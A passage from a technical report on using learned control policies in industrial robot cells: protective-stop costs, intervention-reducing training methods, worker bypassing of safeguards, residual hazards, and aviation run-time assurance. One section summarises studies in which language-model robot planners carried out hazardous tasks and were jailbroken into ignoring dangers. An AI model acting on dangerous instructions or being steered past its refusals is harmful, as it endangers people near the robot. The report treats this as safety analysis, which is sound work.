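where n is the number of stops per running hour and t is the time lost per stop in seconds.

| Stops per running hour | 10 s, automatic restart | 90 s, operator reset | 10 min, investigation |
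|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 98.4% | 87% | 50% |
| 0.72 | 99.8% | 98.2% | 89% |
| 0.072 | 99.98% | 99.8% | 98.8% |

Stops also take up the operator's time. At six stops per running hour, each robot needs attention for nine of every 69 minutes, so one person could serve at most seven robots and would have no time for other work. If several robots stopped at once, all but one would have to wait.

For some stops, 90 seconds is optimistic. Universal Robots calls a stop that the controller starts after detecting a fault a "Protective Stop". It requires trained staff to find the root cause of each one before anyone resets it, and considers any application that has them daily to be wrongly designed. A policy with a one-in-a-million breach rate, running 16 hours a day, would stop the arm 1.15 times a day on average, so its application would count as wrongly designed if the breaches caused such faults.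 A policy that caused 7.2 stops an hour could also trigger the company's *CODE 163* alarm, which reports more than 50 protective stops on the same joint within eight hours. Universal Robots treats that alarm as a sign of an application error or a failing joint, and warns that ignoring it can void the warranty.

### Keeping the motion generator inside the limits

The easiest remedy is to give the motion generator the same limits as the monitor, less a margin based on measurements. If the monitor is set to 1.0 m per second but may trigger up to 50 mm per second below that limit, and the arm overshoots by up to 3%, the generator can command at most 0.95/1.03, or about 0.92 m per second. This lowers the speed by about 8%, and only where the arm would otherwise move at the limit.

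The generator also has to leave room to brake at a zone boundary. With a deceleration of 2.5 m/s², an arm 5 cm from its own inner boundary may approach it at no more than 0.5 m/s. The integrator can exclude singular poses, or follow the manufacturer's advice to move the robot or the surrounding equipment, or to change the tool's length or angle.

If a path is sound but too fast, software can rescale the speed along it. In the singularity example, a joint had to turn at 5 radians per second. With a command limit of 2.7 radians per second, the arm runs that stretch at 54% of the planned speed, and the tool passes the axis at 0.135 m per second. Accelerations fall with the square of the factor, to 29%, so rescaling also reduces jolts. Because the path does not change, an earlier check against fixed obstacles remains valid, but rescaling cannot help if the path crosses a boundary. A policy trained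 at full speed may behave differently when the arm moves more slowly than it did in training, for instance when picking parts from a moving belt.

Jumps between a policy's commands need smoothing. If the policy issues 20 commands a second, averaging the last three reduces the jumps but delays the motion by about 50 milliseconds, in which a robot moving at 1.0 m per second travels 5 cm. The integrator has to include that lag in the margin at zone boundaries.

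### Slowing down and restarting

An arm can often avoid a stop by slowing down as a person approaches. If the ordinary controller stays slightly below the speed that Parma and colleagues' formula permits at each distance, a monitor that calculates the distance continuously will not trigger a stop. If a person takes four seconds to walk past and the arm runs at half speed during that time, it loses two seconds of work.

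Slowing the arm does not prevent protective stops when the stop field is fixed. If the scanner stops the arm whenever somebody comes within 1.42 m, an arm that has already slowed down will still stop, only more gently. Slowing down then helps only if the cell has room for a second set of limits with a smaller stop field.

Some stops can end without an operator. ISO/TS 15066 allowed a robot under speed and separation monitoring (SSM) to resume by itself once the person had moved far enough away. This is reasonable because the stop did not indicate a fault and the safety-rated sensor can confirm that the distance is restored. The sensor must cover everywhere a person could stand within the protective distance, or the arm may start moving beside someone the sensor cannot detect. The policy should discard any commands it produced before the stop and restart at low speed from the arm's measured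 position.

Stops caused by faults are different. Universal Robots prohibits automatic resets of its "Protective Stop" and requires deliberate user action after an inspection. According to ABB, its monitor keeps the arm still after a tool speed or force violation until the violation ends or someone selects manual mode. An integrator should therefore not add an automatic reset to hide a policy's breaches, however much that would increase availability.

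### Choosing tasks away from people

A robot with several jobs can often pick one on the far side of the cell from the operator. Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*, trained a neural network to make this choice without knowing the robot's safety settings. They argue that manufacturers often hide these settings, and that converting them into usable equations takes considerable work even when available.

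The network receives the positions of the robot's tool and the person, and where each is heading. It predicts the average fraction of normal speed that the safety system will allow over the next 14 seconds, about the duration of one task. Before each task, the robot chooses the available task with the highest predicted fraction.

In the physical test, a Universal Robots UR5e put small boxes into one of four larger ones while an operator packed, inspected and refilled nearby. The robot ran at full speed when the operator was more than 1.6 m away, slowed in steps as the operator came closer, and stopped when the distance fell below 0.6 m. The researchers trained the network on about 90 minutes of ordinary operation.

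| How the robot chose its next box | Average time per task | Average fraction of full speed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 24.7 s | 0.60 |
| In fixed order | 26.8 s | 0.55 |
| Furthest from the operator's current position | 24.5 s | 0.60 |
| Best prediction for the next task | 18.6 s | 0.74 |
| Simulated sequences of future tasks | 20.3 s | 0.72 |

The prediction reduced the time per task by 25% compared with a random choice. Picking the box furthest from the operator hardly helped, because the operator had often moved by the time the arm arrived. The reduction was 19% in a variant where full boxes stayed until all four were full, which gave the robot fewer choices, and 12% in a simulated cell.

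The simulation also included two networks trained on the wrong safety settings, one with three speed steps instead of five and the other with distances 20% too large. Tasks took 6% and 9% longer, respectively, than with the correct network, though both still beat a random choice. A network that is not retrained after the limits change will therefore waste some time, but it cannot make the cell less safe, because the monitor enforces the same limits whichever task the robot chooses.

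The 25% figure comes from a single run of about 25 minutes per method, with 60 to 80 choices in each, so it may differ considerably in another factory. The operator also had to press a button at the start of every operation to tell the system what came next. Faroni and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits repetitive work best.

Their second paper from December 2025, *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Faroni, Spanò and colleagues, 2025), compares several network designs for predicting speed reductions, which is also useful for estimating cycle times. The tests used 1,000 simulated runs. For the speed fraction at a future moment, a simple network that sorts each situation into one of the five speed steps had a typical error of about 0.07. Two networks with more elaborate designs and a memory of past positions had errors of about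 0.27 and 0.28, more than a whole step. The researchers suspect that these networks needed more data.

The paper's text presents the sorting network as the better choice for estimating the current speed fraction, but in its results a network that estimates the fraction directly has the lower error. Both errors are 0.02 or less with perfect position measurements, and they roughly double or triple when the person's measured position is off by about 5 cm. The paper also reports accurate predictions of average speed over 14 and 19 seconds in the physical cell, but it did not test whether a schedule based on them saves time.

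### Training the policy to avoid interventions

The obvious way to teach a policy to stay clear of its limits is to subtract a penalty from its reward at each intervention, but Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found this hard to get right. In one simulated navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 left the number of interventions unchanged, while 0.1 led the policy to put avoiding interventions ahead of everything else, including its performance on the task.

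They compared three alternatives, all on top of the shield that Thumm and Althoff had developed a year earlier. Two of the alternatives check the policy's whole action before it starts, including a full stop at the end, instead of only the next short step. If the action could lead to an intervention, they change it:

- **Proactive replacement** draws random actions until one passes the check. If none passes within a set number of attempts, the robot executes a neutral action, such as not moving.
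- **Proactive projection** looks for a reachable point near the one the policy intended. In the usual case, it shortens the straight line towards that point until nothing blocks it.

The third alternative, PID-Lagrangian, adjusts the penalty during training without directly modifying the actions. It raises the penalty when interventions exceed a target and lowers the penalty when they fall below it.

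In the main robot experiment, a simulated six-joint arm had to reach a target near a person who followed recorded movements. With the shield alone, the trained policy triggered an intervention in 2.5% of its actions. Replacement and projection both reduced this to about 0.25%. Replacement did not lower performance, and projection lowered it slightly. The PID-Lagrangian policy never learned to do the task well while keeping interventions low, even after extensive tuning.

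The ranking was different in the simpler navigation tasks. Projection greatly reduced interventions there with little loss of performance, while replacement, which relies on chance to find a safe action, often failed to find one. PID-Lagrangian did reduce how often the robot touched a wrong button, which the shield did not cover. Learned penalties may therefore suit rules whose violation is merely undesirable. For contact with people, correcting the action before it starts seems better.

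A rate of 0.25% is still high if every intervention needs an operator. With an action every 200 milliseconds, as in Thumm and Althoff's earlier work, it would mean 45 interventions an hour. In these interventions the arm brakes briefly and then continues by itself, so it loses little time, but the same number of stops with a 90-second reset would halve production. Thumm and colleagues also ran the policies on a real arm and describe smoother motion with fewer interventions, but give no counts.

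### Why nuisance stops endanger people

Staff who clear the same harmless stop many times a day have a reason to defeat the safeguard that causes it. The best evidence on how often people defeat safeguards covers machinery in general. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a German survey from 2020 to 2022 of 839 people, most of them safety professionals. On average, they estimated that 27.2% of machines in the companies they knew had a defeated safeguard, and that 10% had one permanently out of action.

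Staff most often defeated safeguards during troubleshooting and fault clearance, according to 63.3% of respondents. Frequent robot stops create these tasks. Just over a quarter of the respondents knew of an accident caused by a defeated safeguard.

Of the respondents, 45.4% said that staff frequently or permanently defeated movable guards such as interlocked gates, but only 14.9% said so of protective devices such as light barriers. DGUV explains that people generally find protective devices less of a hindrance. A light curtain that interrupts work six times an hour could easily lose that advantage.

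The figures are estimates, and people interested in the subject may be over-represented because the survey recruited respondents at safety events and through social media. It is also uncertain whether the problem has become smaller. For *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues questioned about 1,000 experts and investigated about 200 machines. DGUV reported that protective devices were bypassed on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines, whereas KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) gives 37% as the share of protective devices bypassed. The newer survey's overall figure is lower, but its estimate for wood and metal companies alone was 39.6%, so the difference may partly reflect a different mix of industries.

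Neither survey counted changes to a robot's software limits, which need no tools and leave nothing visible on the machine. Universal Robots' advice on the C153 stop includes raising the force limit in 5 N steps, up to a total of 25 N, until the stops cease, if the risk assessment allows it. The assessment is essential because the limit at which the stops cease does not show how much force a person can tolerate. ABB's monitor has a "NoStop" setting that gives a warning instead of stopping the robot when a limit is violated. This can help an integrator count violations in an empty, fenced cell, but if somebody leaves it on, the limit no longer protects anyone. Regularly comparing the safety checksum with the accepted one would reveal both kinds of change.

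KANBrief traces much of the defeating of safeguards to machines that offer no safe way to set them up or troubleshoot them. In a robot cell, staff therefore need a quick and safe way to clear a stop, for example by disconnecting the policy and moving the arm out of the violation at reduced speed. In companies where managers tolerated defeating, respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and reported accidents about twice as often. The survey cannot show how much of these differences the managers caused.

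Protective stops also wear the brakes and strain the grip on the load. A robot that stops six times an hour makes 36,000 stops in a year of 6,000 operating hours. If the arm brakes mechanically from full speed each time, the brakes wear and the stopping distance grows, until it may exceed the distance the integrator used to set the limits. The gripper also has to hold more than the part's weight during a hard stop. A 5 kg part weighs 49 N, but if the arm is lowering it at 1.0 m per second and stops evenly over 0.1 seconds, the gripper has to hold about twice that. A gripper chosen to hold 50% more than the part's weight would drop it.

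### Whether to keep the stops as warnings

Removing too many stops can discard useful information, because each stop is evidence that the policy has met a situation it cannot handle or that the robot has changed. A rise in stops may be the first sign of a loose joint, a wrong payload setting or a new supplier's parts. Rescaling and projection can hide such problems, because the arm keeps working while the policy's commands get worse. Universal Robots requires staff to investigate every fault stop, a rule based on the assumption that stops can reveal such problems.

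But stops are a poor measure, because they record only the moments when the motion reached a limit, and staff who see dozens a day will reset them without looking. The software that prevents stops can provide the same information earlier if it logs every command it slows, smooths or replaces. Suppose it makes 200 corrections an hour. If they are roughly independent, a 25% rise would be distinguishable from chance within an hour. With one stop every 14 hours, even a doubling would take about 100 hours of operation to notice. But corrections come in clusters, so the integrator should first record their normal variation over several weeks.

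It is therefore better to design the cell so that routine stops do not occur, and to log what would have caused them. At one stop every 14 hours, staff have time to investigate each one properly. The integrator can also set a correction rate above which the cell switches from the policy to a fixed program until someone finds the cause.

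## Finding the hazards that remain within the limits

A robot cell can injure people even if its monitor rarely has to stop the arm, because some injuries happen while every speed, position and force is within its limit. Anything that can still cause harm within those limits is a residual hazard, such as the sideways water jet or the gripper that opens at the wrong moment.

Residual hazards matter more with a policy than with a fixed program. The monitor stops the arm whenever a policy breaches a limit, so the frequency of breaches makes little difference. But the monitor does not intervene when a policy causes harm inside the limits, so the policy's error rate directly affects how often people get hurt, unless the integrator adds another measure.

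### Matching each hazard to a limit

The integrator starts with a list of hazards, using the method and broad hazard types in ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing the risks of machinery. Annex A in Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics* lists the significant hazards of the robot itself. Part 1 leaves the hazards of welding, laser cutting and machining to the application's designer, so the integrator also needs the list in Annex A of Part 2.

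Even that list is incomplete. The introduction to Part 2 of ISO's *Robotics* (2025) explains that robot applications are too varied for a list of every significant hazard. It contrasts a hot metal bolt, which is small but harmful, with a box of paper tissues, which is large but harmless. A policy that picks from a mixed bin might lift both within a minute, so the integrator has to list the objects the robot can reach as well as its movements.

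For each hazard, the integrator then looks for a monitored quantity whose limit would keep the harm tolerable whatever the policy does. If there is none, the hazard is residual. Sometimes a limit works only under a condition that the monitor does not check, and the integrator has to write that condition down and make sure it holds in some other way.

| Hazard | Closest monitored quantity | What the limit leaves open |
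|---|---|---|
| The arm strikes someone walking past | Speed and separation | Nothing, if the limits are right |
| The arm squeezes a hand against the table | Force | Sharp edges, where a small force is enough to injure |
| A hot part touches skin | None | Any contact |
| The gripper drops a part | Height of the tool | A fall from any permitted height |
| Acid spills from a beaker | Orientation of the tool | Sloshing, and containers gripped at an angle |
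| A spindle keeps turning after a stop | None | Any contact until it stands still |

OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a technical manual from the US workplace safety agency, sorts robot hazards into eight types. A monitor's limits act directly on only two of them, impact and crushing. The others are flying objects, electricity, hydraulics, pneumatics, slips and falls, and environmental hazards such as fumes and hot surfaces.

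A quick way to find hazards that the lists omit is to imagine the arm standing still with its tool on and a part in its gripper. Speed limits cannot prevent any injury that could happen in that state.

### How hard a robot may press on a person

Under PFL, the integrator needs to know how much contact is acceptable. In the standard, quasi-static contact means clamping, and transient contact means a bump that the person can move away from. Annex M of Part 2 now contains limits for both. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) gives the values that ISO/TS 15066 adopted. Annex M may differ in places, so an integrator should check it for the current figures.

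| Body region | Peak pressure when clamped (N/mm²) | Force when clamped (N) |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 1.1 | 65 |
| Skull and forehead | 1.1–1.3 | 130 |
| Chest | 1.2–1.7 | 140 |
| Abdomen | 1.4 | 110 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 1.8–1.9 | 160 |
| Hands and fingers | 1.9–3.0 | 140 |
| Thighs and knees | 2.2–2.5 | 220 |

The pressure and force limits both double for transient contact, except on the head and face, where no higher value applies. A contact fails if it exceeds either limit. When the robot clamps a hand, the first peak may reach the transient limit, but the force that persists must be below the quasi-static limit. DGUV wants the layout to rule out contact with the head, and contact with the eyes or larynx must never occur.

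The pressure limits come from a study of 100 people and mark the point where pressure becomes painful. Each limit is the third quartile of the results, so about three-quarters of the participants would already have felt pain at that pressure. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to prevent even minor injuries. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) points out that the pressure limits apply only when a semi-sharp part clamps the body, and that the limits for blunt contact were preliminary.

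Newer experiments suggest lower limits for impacts. In a worked example in DGUV's *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022), a beta version, a robot that reacts at 50 N may hit the back of a hand with up to 250 N and 2.05 N/mm². Doubling the older clamping values would allow 280 N and at least 3.8 N/mm². For the arm, the limit is 150 N in the new example and at least 300 N under the doubled values. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the new ones depend on the stiffness of the measuring device. But according to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, the standards committees will take the new results into account in the next revision, so a cell designed to use the full older allowance may not meet future limits.

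### Sharp, hot and powered tools

Suppose an arm pushes against a hand with 50 N, which is below every force limit in the table. The pressure depends on the area of contact:

50 N ÷ 100 mm² (1 cm²) = 0.5 N/mm²
50 N ÷ 1 mm² = 50 N/mm²

The first result is about a quarter of the lowest limit for the hand. The second is 26 times that limit and 17 times the highest one. The arm pushes equally hard in both cases, so a force limit that allows contact with a rounded housing also allows contact with the corner of a metal sheet. To stay within 1.9 N/mm² at 50 N, the contact area must be at least 26 mm², a square about 5 mm wide, or larger if the pressure is uneven.

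A needle or blade is more dangerous than this comparison suggests, because the pain study used semi-sharp parts and the limits were not derived for piercing or cutting. A blade also cuts by sliding. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft report on contact with moving parts of any machine, puts sliding contact in a separate group, but ISO sent the draft back to committee and has not published it.

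Even a robot too weak to pose a significant hazard by itself would be dangerous with a scalpel in its gripper. According to IBF Solutions, the 2025 edition of Part 1 has a class for such weak robots and usually requires only PL b for their controls.

The best remedy is a different tool, such as one with rounded edges, one with a spring-loaded sleeve over the blade, or a soft gripper. An orientation limit can also help by keeping sharp edges turned away from the operator and towards the robot, as Universal Robots' *Risk Assessment* suggests. This works for a tool bolted to the arm, but a policy can pick up a metal sheet in several ways, some of which leave a corner sticking out even when the gripper's orientation is within its limits. A fixture that presents each sheet in only one position solves this. Where the built-in functions cannot reduce the risk enough, Universal Robots requires safeguarding,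 such as an enclosure or a light curtain.

A hot part can burn someone however slowly and gently the robot moves it. The integrator can let parts cool before the robot handles them, insulate the gripper, or keep people away until a temperature sensor shows that the part is cool. OSHA also warns that powered tools, such as grinding wheels and power screwdrivers, can throw off fragments when they fail. These tools need a guard strong enough to stop the fragments.

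### Clamping at low speed

Slow motion gives people time to move away, but someone whose hand is trapped can't pull it out. DGUV measures clamping forces on the hand using a spring with a stiffness of 75 N/mm. A robot arm pressing on that spring reaches the 140 N limit within 2 mm of first contact, which takes 7 milliseconds at 250 mm per second and about 0.4 seconds at 5 mm per second.

Now suppose the monitor reacts at 50 N. The force reaches the transient limit of 280 N after another 3.1 mm of travel:

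(280 − 50) ÷ 75 = 3.1 mm

At 250 mm per second, an arm that brakes evenly would have to stop within about 25 milliseconds. If the stop takes 0.1 seconds, the speed has to be below about 60 mm per second. Afterwards the force still has to fall to 140 N. Real arms bend a little and padding absorbs some of the motion, so the actual force may be lower, but only measurement can show by how much. ISO's *Robotics* (2023) describes the instruments and procedures for testing human-robot contact.

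Clamping near a joint is harder to control. A joint torque that produces 50 N at a tool 0.8 m from the axis produces 400 N at a point 0.1 m from it. Doosan Robotics' *Potential Risks* lists several places where the arm's links can trap a limb. Joint position limits can keep the gaps between these links wide enough if the policy can complete its task without folding the arm that far.

The gripper adds another clamping point. OnRobot's *RG2 User Manual* (2016) lists limbs trapped between the gripper's fingers first among the dangers an integrator must consider. The arm's force limit does not cover this hazard because the Universal Robots safety system does not monitor how the end effector works. A gripper with a low maximum force, or one that opens too narrowly for a finger to fit, limits the harm mechanically.

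DGUV allows the integrator to measure only a few selected contact situations if the application and its paths are well planned. A learned policy has no planned paths to select from, so the integrator has to find every place in the permitted envelope where the arm could press someone against a table, post or fixture, and then either remove the hazard or measure there. These measurements must use the certified speed and force limits, because DGUV does not let the integrator count any limitation that is not a safety function, such as a policy's usually gentle approach to the table.

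### Dropped and thrown parts

Suppose the arm moves a 2 kg part horizontally at 1.0 m per second, 1.2 m above the floor, and the gripper opens. The part falls for:

t = √(2 × 1.2 ÷ 9.81) = 0.49 s

In that time it travels about 0.5 m sideways. Its energy when it lands is:

E = 2 × 9.81 × 1.2 + ½ × 2 × 1.0² = 23.5 + 1.0 = 24.5 J

By comparison, 10 kg of arm moving at 1.0 m per second has 5 J of kinetic energy. The part lands at almost 5 m per second, even though the arm stayed within its limits.

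Lowering the speed limit would hardly help. At 0.25 m per second the part would land closer, about 0.12 m away, but it would still hit with 23.6 J. Limiting the height helps much more. If a safety plane keeps the same part below 0.3 m, the energy falls to 6.9 J at the original speed. The arm may not be able to do its job that close to the floor, but it can often carry parts low over a table, so that a dropped part falls a few centimetres onto the table instead of onto someone's feet.

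The greatest distance a part can travel before it lands, whatever the direction of release, is:

R = (v ÷ g) × √(v² + 2gh)

Here v is the part's speed, g is 9.81 m/s² and h is the height. At 1.0 m/s the distance is still about 0.5 m. The end of a long part might reach 2.0 m/s while the tool centre point moves more slowly, and the distance is then 1.07 m. The integrator has to add this distance to the edge of the restricted space, with an allowance for bouncing and rolling.

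In the earlier SSM example, the arm stops when a person comes within 1.42 m, which is farther than the part would fly. But the person may then walk up to the stopped arm while it still holds the part overhead. Under PFL, someone may be standing beneath the part from the start.

OnRobot lists the wrong gripping force and high acceleration as reasons a gripper may drop a part, and Doosan adds a sudden loss of power. *Tools/workpieces*, a chapter in an ABB manual, warns that held parts may drop when pneumatic or hydraulic pressure is released. A spring or self-locking drive that keeps the gripper closed without power removes that cause.

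An interlock can prevent a release in the wrong place. The integrator wires the gripper so that it can open only while the safety controller confirms that the arm is standing still in the drop-off zone. A release command from the policy otherwise has no effect. Because people rely on this interlock, it is a safety function and needs its own performance level.

The speed and zone limits do not prevent a part from slipping out of a bad grip. A test lift can help catch bad grips. The arm raises each part 20 mm, and ordinary software compares its weight with the expected value before the arm carries it higher. This also catches two parts picked up at once. If a dropped part could seriously injure someone, the cell needs a barrier that can stop it, or a layout in which nobody can stand below the arm.

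### Processes that start at the wrong time or keep running

A welding torch, spray gun or laser may be harmless over the workpiece and dangerous half a metre away. A policy that controls when the process starts can start it in any pose the limits permit. The integrator can have the safety controller cut power to the process unless the tool is in a small zone and points in an approved direction.

Stopping the arm may not stop the tool. According to the current safety function table from Universal Robots, a safeguard stop, which an external protective device triggers, does not affect the tool's inputs and outputs, although an emergency stop does. If a tool output controls a running spindle, a person who walks through the light curtain will stop the arm but not the spindle.

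The protective device therefore has to switch off the dangerous process as well as stop the arm. Part 2 has a separate clause on stopping associated equipment. The process may still take longer to stop than the arm. A person walks 4.8 m in the 3 seconds a spindle might need to run down, compared with 0.64 m during the 0.4 seconds of reaction and braking in the earlier example. The integrator has to use the longer time in the distance calculation, fit a brake to the spindle, or keep the gate locked until the spindle stops.

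### The wrong object, and containers that spill

A policy that recognises objects from camera images may pick up a glass bottle instead of a plastic one, or a knife from a tray of spoons. The monitored quantities are the same for either object unless their weights differ. A fixed program would also pick up a knife lying where it expects a spoon, but only in that spot, whereas a policy can look for objects throughout its workspace.

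The simplest measure is to keep dangerous objects out of the robot's reach. The integrator can set the safety planes around a bin that holds only approved parts, and store chemicals and cutting tools outside the restricted space. If the robot has to handle several kinds of object, a barcode reader or scale can confirm each one before the arm leaves the pick-up area. This check must not depend on the policy's own camera and recognition software, because it could then repeat the policy's mistake.

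Part 2 of the robot standard excludes the handling of loads whose nature could lead to dangerous situations, such as molten metals or acids (ISO, 2025), and Part 1 has the same exclusion. An integrator who applies both parts therefore cannot presume that the application meets the European legal requirements for the hazards of such loads, and has to assess them separately.

Limits on tool orientation can keep an open container upright, provided the gripper holds it straight. But a container can spill without tipping. When the arm brakes, the liquid piles up against the leading wall by roughly:

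rise = (width ÷ 2) × (deceleration ÷ g)

A robot that stops evenly from 1.0 m per second in 0.3 seconds decelerates at 3.3 m/s². In a beaker 80 mm wide, the liquid rises by about 14 mm, and sloshing can take it higher. If the stop takes 0.1 seconds, the rise is about 41 mm. A protective stop could therefore splash acid on the person whose approach triggered it, even if the stop works perfectly. A sealed lid is a better solution than a gentler stop, which would need a longer protective distance.

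### Dangerous instructions

Some policies take written or spoken instructions, so a robot might also handle the wrong object because somebody asked it to. In *SafeAgentBench* (2024), Yin, Pang and colleagues gave hazardous household tasks to simulated robots whose planners used language models. Even the most cautious planner refused only about a tenth of the detailed hazardous tasks.

In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) instead tried to get around refusals with specially written prompts. They tested a driving model, a wheeled robot and a robot dog, and often had a 100% success rate.

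Both studies used models from 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. Neither study tested an industrial arm. One measured whether a planner identifies the danger in an ordinary request, and the other measured whether an attacker can get the planner to ignore the danger. Failing to identify danger in ordinary requests is probably the more common problem in a factory. An operator who asks for the cutter means no harm, and the robot should perhaps hand it over, but with the blade pointing away from the operator.

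A policy's refusal of an unsafe instruction cannot replace a safety function, because nobody can assign it a probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH). The integrator should assume that the policy will attempt any task an instruction could describe with the objects within reach. Replacing free text with a short menu of approved tasks leaves far fewer tasks to consider. If free text is necessary, restricting the objects and tools within reach protects people even when the policy misinterprets an instruction.

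### Other machines in the cell

A robot's monitor tracks the position of its own arm but usually not that of the robot next to it. OSHA notes that the restricted spaces of neighboring robots can overlap, so one robot may hit a worker who is attending to another, or trap the worker between the two. Two arms that each stay within a limit of 250 mm per second can approach each other at 500 mm per second. With fixed programs, the arms take turns in a shared area because an engineer wrote the sequence. With policies, the safety controllers have to enforce the turns by letting one arm into the area only while the other is confirmed to be outside.

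Light contact with equipment can also be enough to cause harm. A force of a few newtons can press the start button of a machine that someone is cleaning. A 20 kg cabinet, 0.4 m deep, tips over if the arm pushes it at a height of 1.5 m with about 26 N:

20 × 9.81 × 0.2 ÷ 1.5 = 26 N

This is well below a 50 N force limit. The integrator can bolt the cabinet down, cover the button, or place both beyond a safety plane that accounts for the whole arm and its load.

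### Stops that trap a person or release a load

If the arm stops while pressing someone against a table, stopping prolongs the harm. DGUV requires that a trapped person always have a way to get free, such as a switch that releases the mechanical brakes. The switch has to be within reach of someone with only one free hand. Releasing the brakes can let the arm sink under its own weight, so the integrator should test the procedure with a dummy or force gauge everywhere clamping is possible.

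A gripper that needs a signal from the robot to stay closed may open when an emergency stop affects the tool's outputs, and drop its part on the person who pressed the button. IBF Solutions reports that the 2025 standard also requires a safety function for normal stops, such as at the end of a shift, so that they don't release the load unintentionally.

The integrator therefore has to decide which outputs a stop should turn off. Spindles, lasers and spray guns should turn off, but grippers, vacuum pumps and magnets should usually stay on, so a single relay that cuts power to all of them is usually wrong. The integrator also needs to test each kind of stop with the real part in the gripper, including a complete loss of electricity and compressed air.

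### Injuries while the robot worked as intended

OSHA describes four accidents, and in three of them the robot was doing what its program told it to do.

In one accident, a worker entered the restricted space during automatic operation, and the robot pinned the worker between the back end of its arm and a post. OSHA suggests that the fencing was inadequate and that the post, which the accident report called a "safety pole", created the crushing hazard. A safety plane for the tool might not have helped, because the back of the arm crushed the worker.

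In another case, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor sent a signal, the robot resumed its programmed path, and the arm struck the worker. A policy that waits for a clear camera image could also resume motion when somebody wipes the lens. The cell therefore needs a restart interlock, which keeps the arm still until a person outside confirms that nobody is inside.

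The third incident happened during programming. The robot worked as integrated, but the worker did not expect its next movement. OSHA lists poor visibility and unfamiliarity with the program among the possible causes. Nobody can learn a policy's movements the way an operator learns a program, so unfamiliarity may become a more common cause.

Four examples cannot show how often such accidents occur. OSHA also cites studies from Sweden and Japan in which many robot accidents happened during programming, testing or maintenance rather than normal operation. An integrator who looks for residual hazards only in the production cycle would miss the hazards in those tasks.

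### What changes when a policy makes the choices

Many of these hazards are the same when the robot runs a fixed program. The blade is just as sharp, the spindle takes just as long to run down, and a trapped person needs the same brake release. A good risk assessment of a conventional cell will already have dealt with them, though perhaps by relying on the programmed path. For example, DGUV recommends turning edges away from the operator during travel and designing paths defensively, but neither measure can be relied on if a policy chooses the path.

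The hazards that grow depend on which object the robot takes, how it grips the object and when it acts. OSHA observes that a robot's movements are predictable as long as the workpiece and surroundings stay the same, but companies often want a policy because these vary.

Suppose a program drops one part in 100,000 and a policy drops one in 1,000. At 300 picks an hour and 6,000 hours a year, the program drops 18 parts a year and the policy 1,800. If someone's foot is under 1% of the dropped parts, the expected number of hits rises from about one every five or six years to 18 a year. Each hit is equally severe, but the risk assessment also has to consider likelihood, and measures that were adequate for the program, such as safety shoes and a warning sign, may not be enough for the policy.

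A policy can also reduce some of these risks. If it detects that a part is crooked in the gripper, it may put the part down and try again, while a simple program would carry on. But to claim a drop rate below one in 100,000 at 95% confidence, the integrator would need about 300,000 picks without a drop, or 1,000 hours of work. The result would apply only to similar parts and conditions. A barrier between the arm and people's feet doesn't need such a trial, and it still protects them after somebody retrains the policy.

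## What aviation's run-time assurance standard asks for

Aviation engineers face much the same problem as an integrator with a learned policy. They want to use software that nobody can fully verify in advance, such as a neural network that flies a drone, without depending on it for safety. In run-time assurance (RTA), they leave that software unassured and pair it with an assured monitor and an assured fallback that takes over when necessary. ASTM International's standard for RTA, F3269, includes a method for working out which dangers a monitor and its fallback cover. An integrator can apply that method to a robot cell.

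### From the Simplex architecture to F3269

The idea comes from industrial control. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, described a way to install new control software while a process keeps running. A trusted controller stays ready and takes over if the new software misbehaves. They demonstrated the method on equipment that deposits thin films in chipmaking.

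Lui Sha, one of the four researchers, generalised the idea in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as switching between a simple, high-assurance controller and a complex, high-performance one. The combination keeps the safety of the simple controller and gains the features of the complex one.

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace how this became an aviation standard. They helped revise the standard, and one of them worked for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory applied the name "run time assurance" to the design in 2013, and a 2015 study extended it from one fallback to several. ASTM published the first edition of the standard in 2017 as *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft*.

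The current edition is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The 2017 edition dealt with how unmanned aircraft fly, but the 2021 edition refers to a "larger system", which can be a whole aircraft or one part of it, and allows for use on manned aircraft and ground systems. This wider wording makes the method easier to transfer to factory robots, although the standard does not mention them.

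### The parts of a run-time assurance system

Aircraft makers normally rely on design-time assurance, which means showing before the first flight that each component is reliable enough. The standard calls anything that has not gone through this process a complex function, and four assured components surround it.

| Component | What it does | Closest equivalent in a robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Produces the output the designer would like to use | The learned policy |
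| Input manager | Checks the data that the other assured components use | Plausibility checks on encoder signals |
| Safety monitor | Decides whether the complex function may stay in control | Comparison of measured motion with the limits |
| Switch | Passes on exactly one output at a time | The logic that overrides the policy and starts a stop |
| Recovery function | Supplies a safe alternative output | Braking to a standstill |

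The term "safety monitor" therefore has a narrower meaning in aviation than in robotics, where one safety-rated unit usually also checks the inputs and triggers the stop.

The input manager conditions data and checks its dynamic consistency. Data conditioning removes impossible values, such as a compass heading of 5,000 degrees. The dynamic consistency check compares independent measurements using a model of how the system behaves. Only this second check would catch a frozen camera image, for example by comparing it with data from a scanner that detects someone walking.

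The recovery function may use only data that has passed through the input manager. A shield that plans its braking from unchecked position data from cameras would not meet this requirement, even if its braking calculation were correct.

### The trigger threshold and the predefined bounds

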